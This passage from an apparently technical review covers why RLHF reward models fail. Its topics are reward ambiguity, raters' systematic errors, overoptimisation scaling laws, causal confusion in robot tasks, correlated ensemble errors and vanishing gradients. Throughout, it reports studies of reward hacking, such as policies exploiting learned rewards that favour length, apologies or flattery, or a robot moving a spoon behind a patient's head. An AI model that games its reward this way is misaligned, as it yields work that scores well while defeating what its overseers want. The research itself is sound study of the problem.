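Ambiguity does harm when the candidate rewards disagree about what to do, as with the safe and ambitious summaries. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of data they examined, though not error-free comparisons, are adequate if the agent will act optimally in the environment where the data came from. A change of environment can make a harmless ambiguity serious. Suppose a person's behaviour shows that an action is worth 1 on average, and it leads to result X or result Y with equal probability. The two results might be worth 1 each, or 9 and −7. The difference does not matter in the environment where the agent learns. But if the agent then works in an environment where the action leads to X 90% of the time, the action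 is worth 1 under the first reward and 7.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations may place no constraint at all on the inferred value of an action whose consequences have changed. The proof covers rewards that depend on the result of an action as well as on the action itself.

What a person does depends on what she wants and on how well she pursues it, but an observer sees only what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this ambiguity, which watching her in more environments does not resolve. Suppose the supervisor approves a summary with a misquoted table. She may want accuracy and have overlooked the mistake, or she may not care about tables. She may even prefer misquotes and have approved the summary for that reason. Without an assumption about her rationality, any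 reward is compatible with any behaviour, including a reward opposite to the true one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not help. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd, such as that she wanted to do exactly what she did at every moment. A realistic explanation also has to describe her biases, which makes it longer. And for a realistic explanation in which she pursues a goal with certain biases, there is an equally short one in which she wants the opposite and pursues it perversely. The argument is partly informal, because the length of an explanation depends on the language it is written in.

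They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they fall short, which observation alone cannot supply. Standard RLHF already makes such an assumption when it takes people to choose the better answer more often than the worse one. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of the assumptions needed. The argument therefore shows that a reward model's success depends on an assumption that more data of the same kind cannot check, but it doesn't prove that reward models must fail. If the assumption is wrong, as when the supervisor favours smooth misquotes, no one can discover this from her verdicts.

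### Means mistaken for ends

People also choose things for their consequences. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her choice doesn't show whether she likes the taste or dislikes it but wants to be healthy. In the first case, an assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second, it should look for healthier ice cream.

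Marklund and colleagues construct a case in which this confusion leads to the worst possible result, even though the agent is rewarded for useful steps. The agent moves among three states. In the common state it receives a reward of 0, and its attempts to leave rarely succeed. When one does, the agent reaches a stepping stone, where it receives a reward of -1 each turn. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and sends it back to the common state.

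Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 100 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that always moves on averages a reward of about 0.97 per turn. If the reward model wrongly scores the stepping stone at 5, an agent that stays there scores 5 per turn, while one that keeps moving scores about 1.03 because it spends nearly all its time trying to leave the common state. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per turn, the lowest available. With these numbers, any stepping-stone score above about 1 has the same effect.

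Their first theorem generalises the example. Suppose the learned reward blends the true reward with the value of each state, which is the future reward a person expects from that state. If the share of value in the blend stays above some fixed level, however small, then some goal is large enough and hard enough to reach again that the agent will settle on the stepping stone.

Two more theorems show how ordinary comparisons could produce such a reward. Raters compare two one-step clips that start from the same state and prefer the one that leads to a more promising state. The standard method assumes they are judging only the reward within each clip. Given unlimited comparisons that link all the states, it learns each state's value instead of its reward. With the numbers above, the common state, stepping stone and goal would score about 0, 97 and 99, and the agent would again stop one step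 short. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues point to an agent trained with a learned reward on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, and finishing the level ended the game. It stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. They acknowledge that their theorem about blends covers only the three-state example and their definition of a blend is probably too strict for real tasks. The problem they describe can arise only when the agent cannot reach the goal often and can repeat a useful but unrewarding step. In the summarisation recipe, which gives one score for each finished summary, the agent has no intermediate step to repeat. Agents that receive rewards during long tasks are more at risk of this problem.

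A result by Knox and colleagues (2024), which Marklund and colleagues discuss, limits the argument further. If raters judge each action against the best available one, an agent that treats their judgements as rewards still learns the best policy. The best action always scores zero and every other action scores less, so the agent gains nothing by lingering. Rewards for progress are harmless for apparently the same reason, since an agent that earns points only for moving closer to the goal cannot collect them by standing still. However, Knox and colleagues also found that agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the comparison with the best action.

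### Raters who disagree

So far the feedback has come from one person with one standard. With several raters, there may be no single reward to recover. Suppose three raters compare a short summary (A), a complete one (B) and a readable one (C).

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Each of the three raters is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No score can match every majority, because it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory.

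A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on equal numbers of these comparisons gives all three summaries the same score, so it predicts a 50-50 split for each pair when the true split is 67% to 33%. Its average loss cannot fall below 0.69, while a model that predicted the splits correctly would reach 0.64. A larger network does not help, because it still gives each summary a single score.

A model that reads both summaries together and predicts which one people will choose can represent the cycle. No kind of summary is then best for the agent to learn, because each loses to another by two votes to one. However, an agent that wrote each kind a third of the time would lose to none of them on average. Alternatively, the developer can fit a separate score for each rater. This fits all three sets of preferences perfectly, but someone still has to decide how to combine them.

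Disagreement among raters causes problems even when their preferences don't form a cycle. If 60% of raters want short summaries and 40% want complete ones, a single score favours short summaries for everyone. A reward model whose inputs don't identify the rater cannot learn to score summaries differently for each group, and it cannot distinguish the minority's preferences from random error.

### What would lift each limit

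To detect and correct a systematic error, the developer needs some labels from a source that does not share it. A small number can be enough to detect the error. If the accountant checks 100 of the supervisor's verdicts and finds that she picked the accurate summary 40 times, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the result is hard to explain as chance. Correcting the reward takes more labels. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive judgements based on the full record with many cheap ones based on part of it.

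Showing the evaluator the full record would remove the partial view, if she had time to read it and could understand it. Lang and colleagues also consider letting her question the agent about what happened, which works only if she can elicit its real beliefs in terms she understands. Other proposals help her, for instance by having two models debate in front of her. When none of this is possible, a belief model may recover part of what is missing, and the most useful additional examples are those in which she notices a kind of flaw she usually misses.

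When the feedback fits several reward functions, the developer needs a different kind of data. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone, provided that each resolves some ambiguity the other does not. They add that most sources from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so observations from several environments may help more than a second type of label from the same one. For the safe and ambitious summaries, it would be enough to ask the rater one more question, whether they would take the safe summary over an even chance of an excellent or a useless one. Resolving the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe requires an assumption about human error, which the developer can at least state openly and compare with what is known about how people make mistakes.

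Developers can separate means from ends by showing raters complete runs, which leave little future reward to anticipate, or by changing the formula that connects choices to rewards. Marklund and colleagues model raters' choices with a formula that adds the value of the final state to the rewards within the clip. In the three-state example, someone who knew that the scores of 0, 97 and 99 were values, and how the states follow one another, could calculate the true rewards of 0, −1 and 100. The comparisons contained the right goal, but the standard formula gave the wrong rewards, so this is a reward-model failure by the definitions used here.

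When raters disagree, a reward model can learn each rater's standard if the data records who gave each label. The developer still has to choose the rule for combining those standards, because two developers with identical labels could reasonably choose different rules.

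## When the reward model is too weak

Even when the feedback contains the information the task requires, the reward model may be too small to learn it, or may have been trained on too few labels or on summaries too different from the ones the agent now writes.

These weaknesses cause errors on different data. A reward model that is too small makes mistakes even on its own training labels. One trained on too few labels fits those labels but does worse on new summaries of the same kind. One trained on labels with poor coverage does well on both and makes mistakes only on the agent's new output, which is often unlabelled. A large network can memorise its labels, though, so a good fit to them does not show that it is large enough for the task.

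### An early example from music

In the winter of 2019–20, the writer Gwern tried to improve a language model that composed tunes in ABC, a text notation for music. He describes the project in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*. He gathered about 7,400 ratings over 23 rounds and trained the model with code OpenAI had released. In a blind comparison, he preferred the trained model's tunes in 93 of 210 pairs (44%), which is no sign of improvement.

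Gwern wanted tunes he liked and rated them himself, so flawed feedback was an unlikely cause of the failure. He suspected the reward model because it seemed to perform poorly, the policy easily found bad tunes that the model scored highly, and some of OpenAI's tasks had needed up to 60,000 ratings. But he could not rule out bad training settings. In *on learning to summarize*, the blogger nostalgebraist similarly asked whether the success of OpenAI's summarisation project came from a good reward model or from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's discussion made it hard to tell.

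One fault was in the OpenAI code, which gave −1 to any sample without a full stop near its start, a rule meant for English prose. Most ABC tunes contain no full stops, so every tune scored −1 and the policy had nothing to learn from until Gwern removed the rule. The fault did not depend on the ratings or the size of the reward model, so even his own ratings would have failed as a reward if they had passed through the same code.

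Gwern would have had to rate every tune himself during training to tell the remaining explanations apart, which is impractical with millions of tunes.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this problem by replacing the human with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they defined as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, or "proxies", with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could follow the true reward throughout training.

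They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In both cases the true reward rose and then fell, following these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

Here R is the gain in true reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α sets the initial rise, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

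For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. If a larger reward model halves β, the peak doubles to 2.5 and moves to a KL divergence of 25. Best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers to reach it, so a developer using this method would only see the true reward rise.

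As the proxy reward model grew, β fell roughly logarithmically. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed. A larger proxy therefore did little to speed up the early gains, but the policy could train against it for longer before the true reward fell.

Gao and colleagues explain the two numbers by two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions. For each extra point of proxy score, the policy gains on average

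Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

points of true reward. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, the fraction is 0.8. Noise of this kind slows progress but never reverses it. A fall requires something else, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to poor coverage. In ordinary answers, for example, greater length may always go with higher quality, so the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the training data.

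In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty helped prevent this only in the way that stopping training early would, because the true reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The labels in this design are correct by definition, so every fall in true reward is a failure of the reward model. If a developer sees quality rise and then fall, that pattern alone is therefore no reason to blame the feedback. Gao and colleagues say the design's main limitation is that it leaves out signal failure, in which real labels differ from what people intend.

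With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size predicted the labels barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times did not. A developer who tried several model sizes with too little data would find that size made no difference, and might wrongly conclude that the labels contained nothing to learn.

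The size of the reward model still matters with current models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on story preferences from a 32-billion-parameter gold model, and larger judges generally produced better policies. The comparison between judges also depended on how long the policy was trained. With one trained 4-billion-parameter judge, the gold model's rating of the policy peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. With an untrained judge of the same size, the rating never reached 803, but it was 542 at the step where the other had fallen to 501. Comparing only the ends of the two runs would therefore favor the untrained judge, even though the trained judge had produced the better policy earlier.

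### How much more labels can add

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller. More exactly, they prove that

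gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, and p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt.

The proof treats training as a search for the best answer among many whose true rewards come from a normal distribution. M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit any one prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so their expected reward is the mean. At best, the policy chooses the top answer among those 2pM, and the highest of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing an average answer.

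A different argument gives the limit from K. The starting policy chooses answers without regard to their reward. A standard inequality implies that a policy within KL divergence K of it can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

If one answer in a thousand is relevant (p = 0.001) and K is large enough not to matter, the ceiling is:

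| Comparisons | Relevant answers mentioned, at most | Ceiling on the gain | Smallest K that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 60 | 2.9σ | 4.1 |
| 300,000 | 600 | 3.6σ | 6.4 |
| 3 million | 6,000 | 4.2σ | 8.7 |

One tenfold increase in labels raises the ceiling by about 0.7σ, and the next raises it by about 0.6σ. A modest improvement from ten times the data is not evidence that more labels would add no useful information, because perfect labels would give the same pattern.

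Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which reveals the full order. For large M, choosing the highest-ranked relevant answer then gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. Their construction uses an ideal reward model, which gives each answer its expected true reward given the data. Optimising such a model never lowers the true reward on average, so in theory the true reward should level off, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it fell. Real reward models can cause a fall because they are not ideal in this sense.

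To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-n reached, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The data clearly rule out fast growth but hardly distinguish √(log M) from log M. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies, and the trend persisted with noisy labels.

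The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of labels, because larger datasets also covered more prompts. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The rewards also departed from the normal distribution that the theory assumes. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected existing answers instead of training policies.

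### Reading a floor off a scaling curve

Suppose a developer trains reward models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters on the same labels. On held-out comparisons they make errors 30%, 25% and 22.5% of the time. A common way to extend such a series is a power law with a constant:

error = c + a · N^(−b)

where N is the number of parameters and c is the floor that the error approaches. The two improvements were 5 points and 2.5 points. If each tenfold increase in size keeps bringing half the previous improvement, all the later ones together add up to 2.5 points, so the floor is 20%. For any three errors E₁, E₂ and E₃ at equal multiples of size, the same calculation is

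c = (E₁E₃ − E₂²) / (E₁ + E₃ − 2E₂)

The estimate that a 20% error would remain with any reward model is fragile, so it is weak evidence of a signal failure. If the largest model's error were 20.8% instead of 22.5%, the formula would put the floor at about zero. With 1,000 held-out comparisons, the standard error of the 22.5% figure is 1.3 points, so chance alone could account for the difference. With 10,000, it is 0.4 points, but the choice of formula still matters. The results of Aouad and colleagues show how closely two different formulas can fit the same points, and some formulas that fit a slowing curve have no floor.

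Even a real floor may come from the data. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, reports large improvements from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and small ones from 8 billion to 14 billion. It suggests that the largest model may have had too little data, partly because that model separated good videos from bad ones less clearly on unfamiliar material. If so, more labels from the same source might lower the floor, which would make the problem a reward-model failure.

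What the floor means also depends on who labelled the test comparisons. If the supervisor did, the floor includes her random slips but not her systematic errors, such as approving misquoted appendix tables. A floor measured against the accountant's labels would be more informative. That floor would be stronger evidence of a signal failure if it also stayed the same when the developer switched to a different family of models and used ten times as many of the supervisor's labels, drawn from the agent's recent summaries.

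### Accurate on the test set, wrong for the agent

Poor coverage is the hardest weakness to see, because the usual test set has the same gaps as the training set. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used a known reward function to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements and trained a small neural network on the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

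| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher scores to smaller values of the spoon's position minus the mouth's, when it should have ignored the sign of the difference. The two rules rank positions the same way in front of the face, but once the spoon passes the mouth, the difference becomes negative and the learned score keeps rising, so the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, high speed happened to be slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion,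 because the reward model relies on features that accompany success without causing it.

The number of labels gave a false impression of coverage. The 52,326 comparisons were all the possible pairs among only 324 recorded movements.

Tien and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement learning had caused the failures. They used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and the successful policy trained on the true reward. In the reaching task, the spinning robot scored 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The policy trained on the learned reward also scored higher in the other two tasks, so training had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly. The result was reversed for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, with the largest dataset. The successful policy scored 816 and the policy trained on the learned reward only 191, so Tien and colleagues attributed that failure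 to reinforcement learning.

The developer of the summariser could run the same check with summaries that the accountant has corrected. If the reward model scores the agent's faulty summaries above the corrected ones, more training on that reward will not help. The check would not show whether the fault began in the reward model or in the supervisor's verdicts. Tien and colleagues could rule out the verdicts as the source only because their labels were correct by construction.

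Larger reward models did not reliably solve the problem. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the recorded movements, but further from it on the movements the trained robot produced. For the itch task, neither more capacity nor more data was enough. Performance improved greatly when the researchers gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. This information could be computed from the existing inputs, so the signal was adequate and the network had failed to extract it.

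When the reward model for the feeding task could not observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though it could not observe the food either. This case is closer to a flawed reward signal than to a weak reward model, since the labels depended on information missing from the reward model's inputs.

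Reward models for language also learn features that correlate with quality but don't themselves make an answer better. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text among them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which the policy exploited.

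*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features at once, so correcting for length can redirect the policy towards flattery or a confident tone. Annotators also favour long and flattering answers, so better coverage would correct only the bias that the reward model adds to theirs.

### Labelling the agent's new output

The obvious remedy for poor coverage is to collect labels on what the agent now writes and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues use their formula for reinforcement learning to calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β · d · log k to the final true reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Fresh labels would then reduce the losses from leaving the training data, but not those from ordinary noise.

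Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 70 and 160 million parameters. Reward hacking declined over four rounds. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample, but the pooled set was also larger, so some of the benefit may have come from having more data. Gains shrank after the third round, and a little reward hacking remained after the fourth under every method they tried.

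Gwern had tried something similar with his tunes, according to his comment on the nostalgebraist essay. He let the policy drift until it produced tunes that fooled the reward model, then labelled them. The policy found slightly different tunes that fooled it as well. New labels on the agent's output help only if the reward model generalizes from them, and Gwern's may have been too small, or may still have had too few ratings, to do so.

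### What ensembles can repair

A developer can also train several reward models and average their scores. If each makes different mistakes, an answer that one overrates will gain little from the others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the errors are unbiased, a policy trained on the average approaches the performance of one trained on the true reward as the number of reward models grows. Reward hacking persists when the models share errors.

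Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how quickly shared errors use up the benefit. If J reward models have errors of equal variance and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the ensemble reduces the variance as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent models would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of models is worth more than two. Afrin and Shihab point to earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembles help more when their members differ before they learn from preferences than when they differ only in that last stage of training.

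Disagreement between the models can be a sign of poor coverage, since models that agree on familiar answers may diverge on strange ones. But models can agree and still be wrong. Suppose every model in the ensemble gives one point too many to answers with bold text. The scores would be the same if bold text deserved the extra point. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, nobody can detect a shared error from the models' scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. If all the models learned from the supervisor's verdicts, they will all approve misquoted appendix tables, and averaging their scores will not fix the signal failure.

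Even models from different developers can share enough errors to make their average verdict a misleading reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it with the average verdict of four evaluators: the model itself and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the average verdict kept rising while accuracy fell. The researchers could detect the fall only because they had the correct answers to the problems.

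## When the reward is adequate and the agent still does not learn

An agent can fail to learn even when the reward scores every answer correctly. Training relies on score differences between the agent's answers, so if they all receive nearly the same score, training has little to reinforce.

### Eight answers that all score zero

Suppose the agent writes eight summaries of one report, and the accountant gives 1 to a faultless summary and 0 to any other. Many current algorithms compare each reward with the average for its group:

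change in the policy ∝ (1/8) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄) · ∇ log π(yᵢ|x)

Here rᵢ is the reward of summary yᵢ, r̄ is the average of the eight rewards, and ∇ log π(yᵢ|x) is the direction to move the policy's parameters to make yᵢ more probable. The sum estimates the policy gradient, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest.

If one summary is faultless, the average is 0.125. That summary gets a weight of 0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each, so training makes the faultless one more likely. If all eight contain an error, the average is 0, every weight is 0, and the sum is zero. The agent does not change, even though the accountant judged all eight correctly. Eight scores of 1, or eight scores of 0.4, would have the same effect.

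Subtracting the average is not to blame. Without it, eight zeros would still give zero. Eight scores of 0.4 would push up the probability of every sampled summary, but these pushes cancel on average, because the probabilities of all possible summaries must add up to 1:

Σ π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This enlarges small differences in score, including those caused by the reward model's errors, but has nothing to enlarge when all the rewards in a group are equal.

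An agent that succeeds 10% of the time fails all eight attempts in 43% of groups. The figure rises to 92% at a success rate of 1%, and to 99% at 0.1%. Sampling more answers finds more successes, but learning would still be slow even if the developer could calculate the gradient exactly. For example, suppose a policy with a single parameter θ writes a faultless summary with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Its average reward is p, and the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), which is also the variance of the reward. The slope is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.001 when p is 0.1%. Supervised training on a faultless summary raises log p instead, and the slope of log p is 1 − p, which is largest when success is rare. The table shows how long each method would take to reach a 50% success rate, in arbitrary units and with very small steps.

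| Success rate at the start | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 3 |
| 1% | 108 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 8 |

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version for language models. For rewards between −1 and 1, the size of the gradient for one prompt is at most

6 · L · γ · s^(2/3)

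where L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its parameters, and s is the standard deviation of the reward across the answers the policy would write. If s falls to a thousandth of its value, this ceiling falls to a hundredth. The average reward does not appear in the formula, so the gradient can vanish while the agent is still doing badly.

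They then looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward with almost no spread, often because the models continued the text of the prompt instead of doing the task. Reinforcement learning barely improved the rewards on these prompts. In one dataset of questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for supervised training.

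Too little exploration could also explain this, so Razin and colleagues repeated the test on classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still stalled on the inputs with little spread, while supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on them. In the language tasks, a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature and a bonus for varied output did not help, but a short round of supervised training before reinforcement learning did. On the story questions, a round with 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the usual training steps led to 96% of the reward achieved with the full round.

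### Tasks the agent never solves

The extreme case is an agent that never succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies this case with a puzzle. The model reads a list of connections describing a star-shaped graph, in which ten branches of ten nodes run out from a centre, and must write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. A checker gives a reward only for the correct path. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never found a correct path during training with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its success rate stayed at zero.

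Three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed. Two of them reward each reasoning step by the change in success rate it produces, which they estimate by having the model finish the answer several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If no attempt succeeds, both rates are zero, so every step gets zero reward. The third method encourages at least one success among several attempts, but training became unstable and the model's answers degenerated into repeated characters.

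Prakash and Buvanesh also tried scoring the steps with two stronger models, which solved the puzzle about 65% and 85% of the time. More than half the steps earned a reward in some runs, but the agent still failed to learn. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models differed too much from the agent for their step scores to guide it. So a reward has to vary for the agent to learn, but variation alone isn't enough.

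Adding an equal number of easier puzzles, with five branches of five nodes, allowed the model to learn to solve the hard puzzles too, with the same algorithm and reward. Puzzles with two branches of five nodes, or five branches of two, were too easy to help. With two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the puzzles and none of the hard half. A developer who saw only the average might have thought the agent was halfway to solving the hard task. Mixing all the difficulties together also worked, so a developer does not have to guess which one will help.

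These results come from one kind of puzzle and one small model. The equivalent for the summariser would be to add shorter reports with fewer figures, if training on those carries over to long ones.

### Correct rankings with scores too close together

A reward model can also cause the problem, even if it ranks every pair of answers correctly. Suppose three equally likely summaries have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a reward model scores them 0.502, 0.501 and 0.500. Its accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order, is 100%, but the variance of its scores is 250,000 times smaller than that of the true rewards.

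Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out what this does to training. They call the variance of the scores across the answers a policy would write to a given prompt the reward variance. If V is its average over the training prompts at the start, the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least

constant · V^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the length of the answers and the network. In the example, the minimum time rises about 63-fold. The earlier result about small gradients did not prove this, because a gradient that starts small might grow quickly. The new proof shows that low variance also limits how fast the gradient can grow.

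A second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One ranks all answers perfectly but gives nearly equal scores to those the policy is likely to write, so the true reward can rise arbitrarily slowly. The other gets almost every ranking wrong but scores one good answer much higher than the rest, so the policy soon concentrates on that answer, provided it already writes it sometimes. A third theorem shows that the better reward model can depend on the policy. If two reward models single out different good answers, training with either is fast for policies that sometimes write the answer it favors and very slow for policies that almost never do. The second and third theorems assume exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

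None of this makes accuracy harmful. Razin and colleagues point out that at almost any level of accuracy, an agent learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others. Accuracy matters more for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

Multiplying all the scores by 500 would fix the example with three summaries. It would not help a reward model that gives clearly different scores to the summaries of some reports and nearly identical scores to the summaries of others, because no single multiplier suits both. In practice, the gradient is also an estimate from a few samples, and multiplying the scores multiplies the noise in that estimate.

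To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its labels, varying the share of prompts for which the labelled answers came from the policy. They also built a flattened version of the true reward by shrinking its scores a thousandfold on half the training prompts, which does not change any ranking. The table shows five of the seven rewards.

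| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on a public dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all labels on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Learned, half of them | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Learned, none of them | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, flattened on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

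Training on the flattened reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models, which is unsurprising because the flattened reward gave the policy almost no learning signal on half the prompts. During roughly the first third of training, using a learned reward model raised the true reward more than training on the unaltered true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner than those from the true reward, and the true reward could fall because of reward hacking.

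The variance figures suggest why training on the true reward was slow. Razin and colleagues rescaled each reward so that its scores, pooled across all prompts, had a variance of about 1. A reward variance of 0.256 therefore means that only about a quarter of the variation in the true reward was between answers to the same prompt. The rest was between prompts, which the policy can't use to raise its reward because it doesn't choose its prompts.

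After half a pass over the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from very few reward models, and one of them, the flattened reward, has perfect accuracy and low variance by design. The figures are also unstable, since the correlation for variance was only 0.41 with a 1-billion-parameter policy. An average of variance and accuracy correlated strongly with the gain in both cases (0.94 and 0.89).

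A further experiment used four public reward models to train several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy, so a benchmark that ranks reward models without considering the policy cannot identify the best one for every agent. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy, and the score it gave rose the most during training, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

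A short gold-reward control replaces the summariser's reward model with the accountant's verdicts. The agent may learn less in this control than it did from the reward model, even if training on the accountant's verdicts would produce a better agent in the end.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported a similar pattern earlier in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They trained three sizes of the T5 language model to answer factual questions, using reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness at various levels of accuracy. Policies did best with moderately accurate reward models. But Chen and colleagues measured success with other reward models that were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the most accurate ones used in training, so some of this pattern may come from measurement error. For relevance and completeness, the reward models that produced the best policies gave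 more varied scores than the most accurate ones, as the later theory would suggest, but for factuality their scores varied less.

### Low scores and no success

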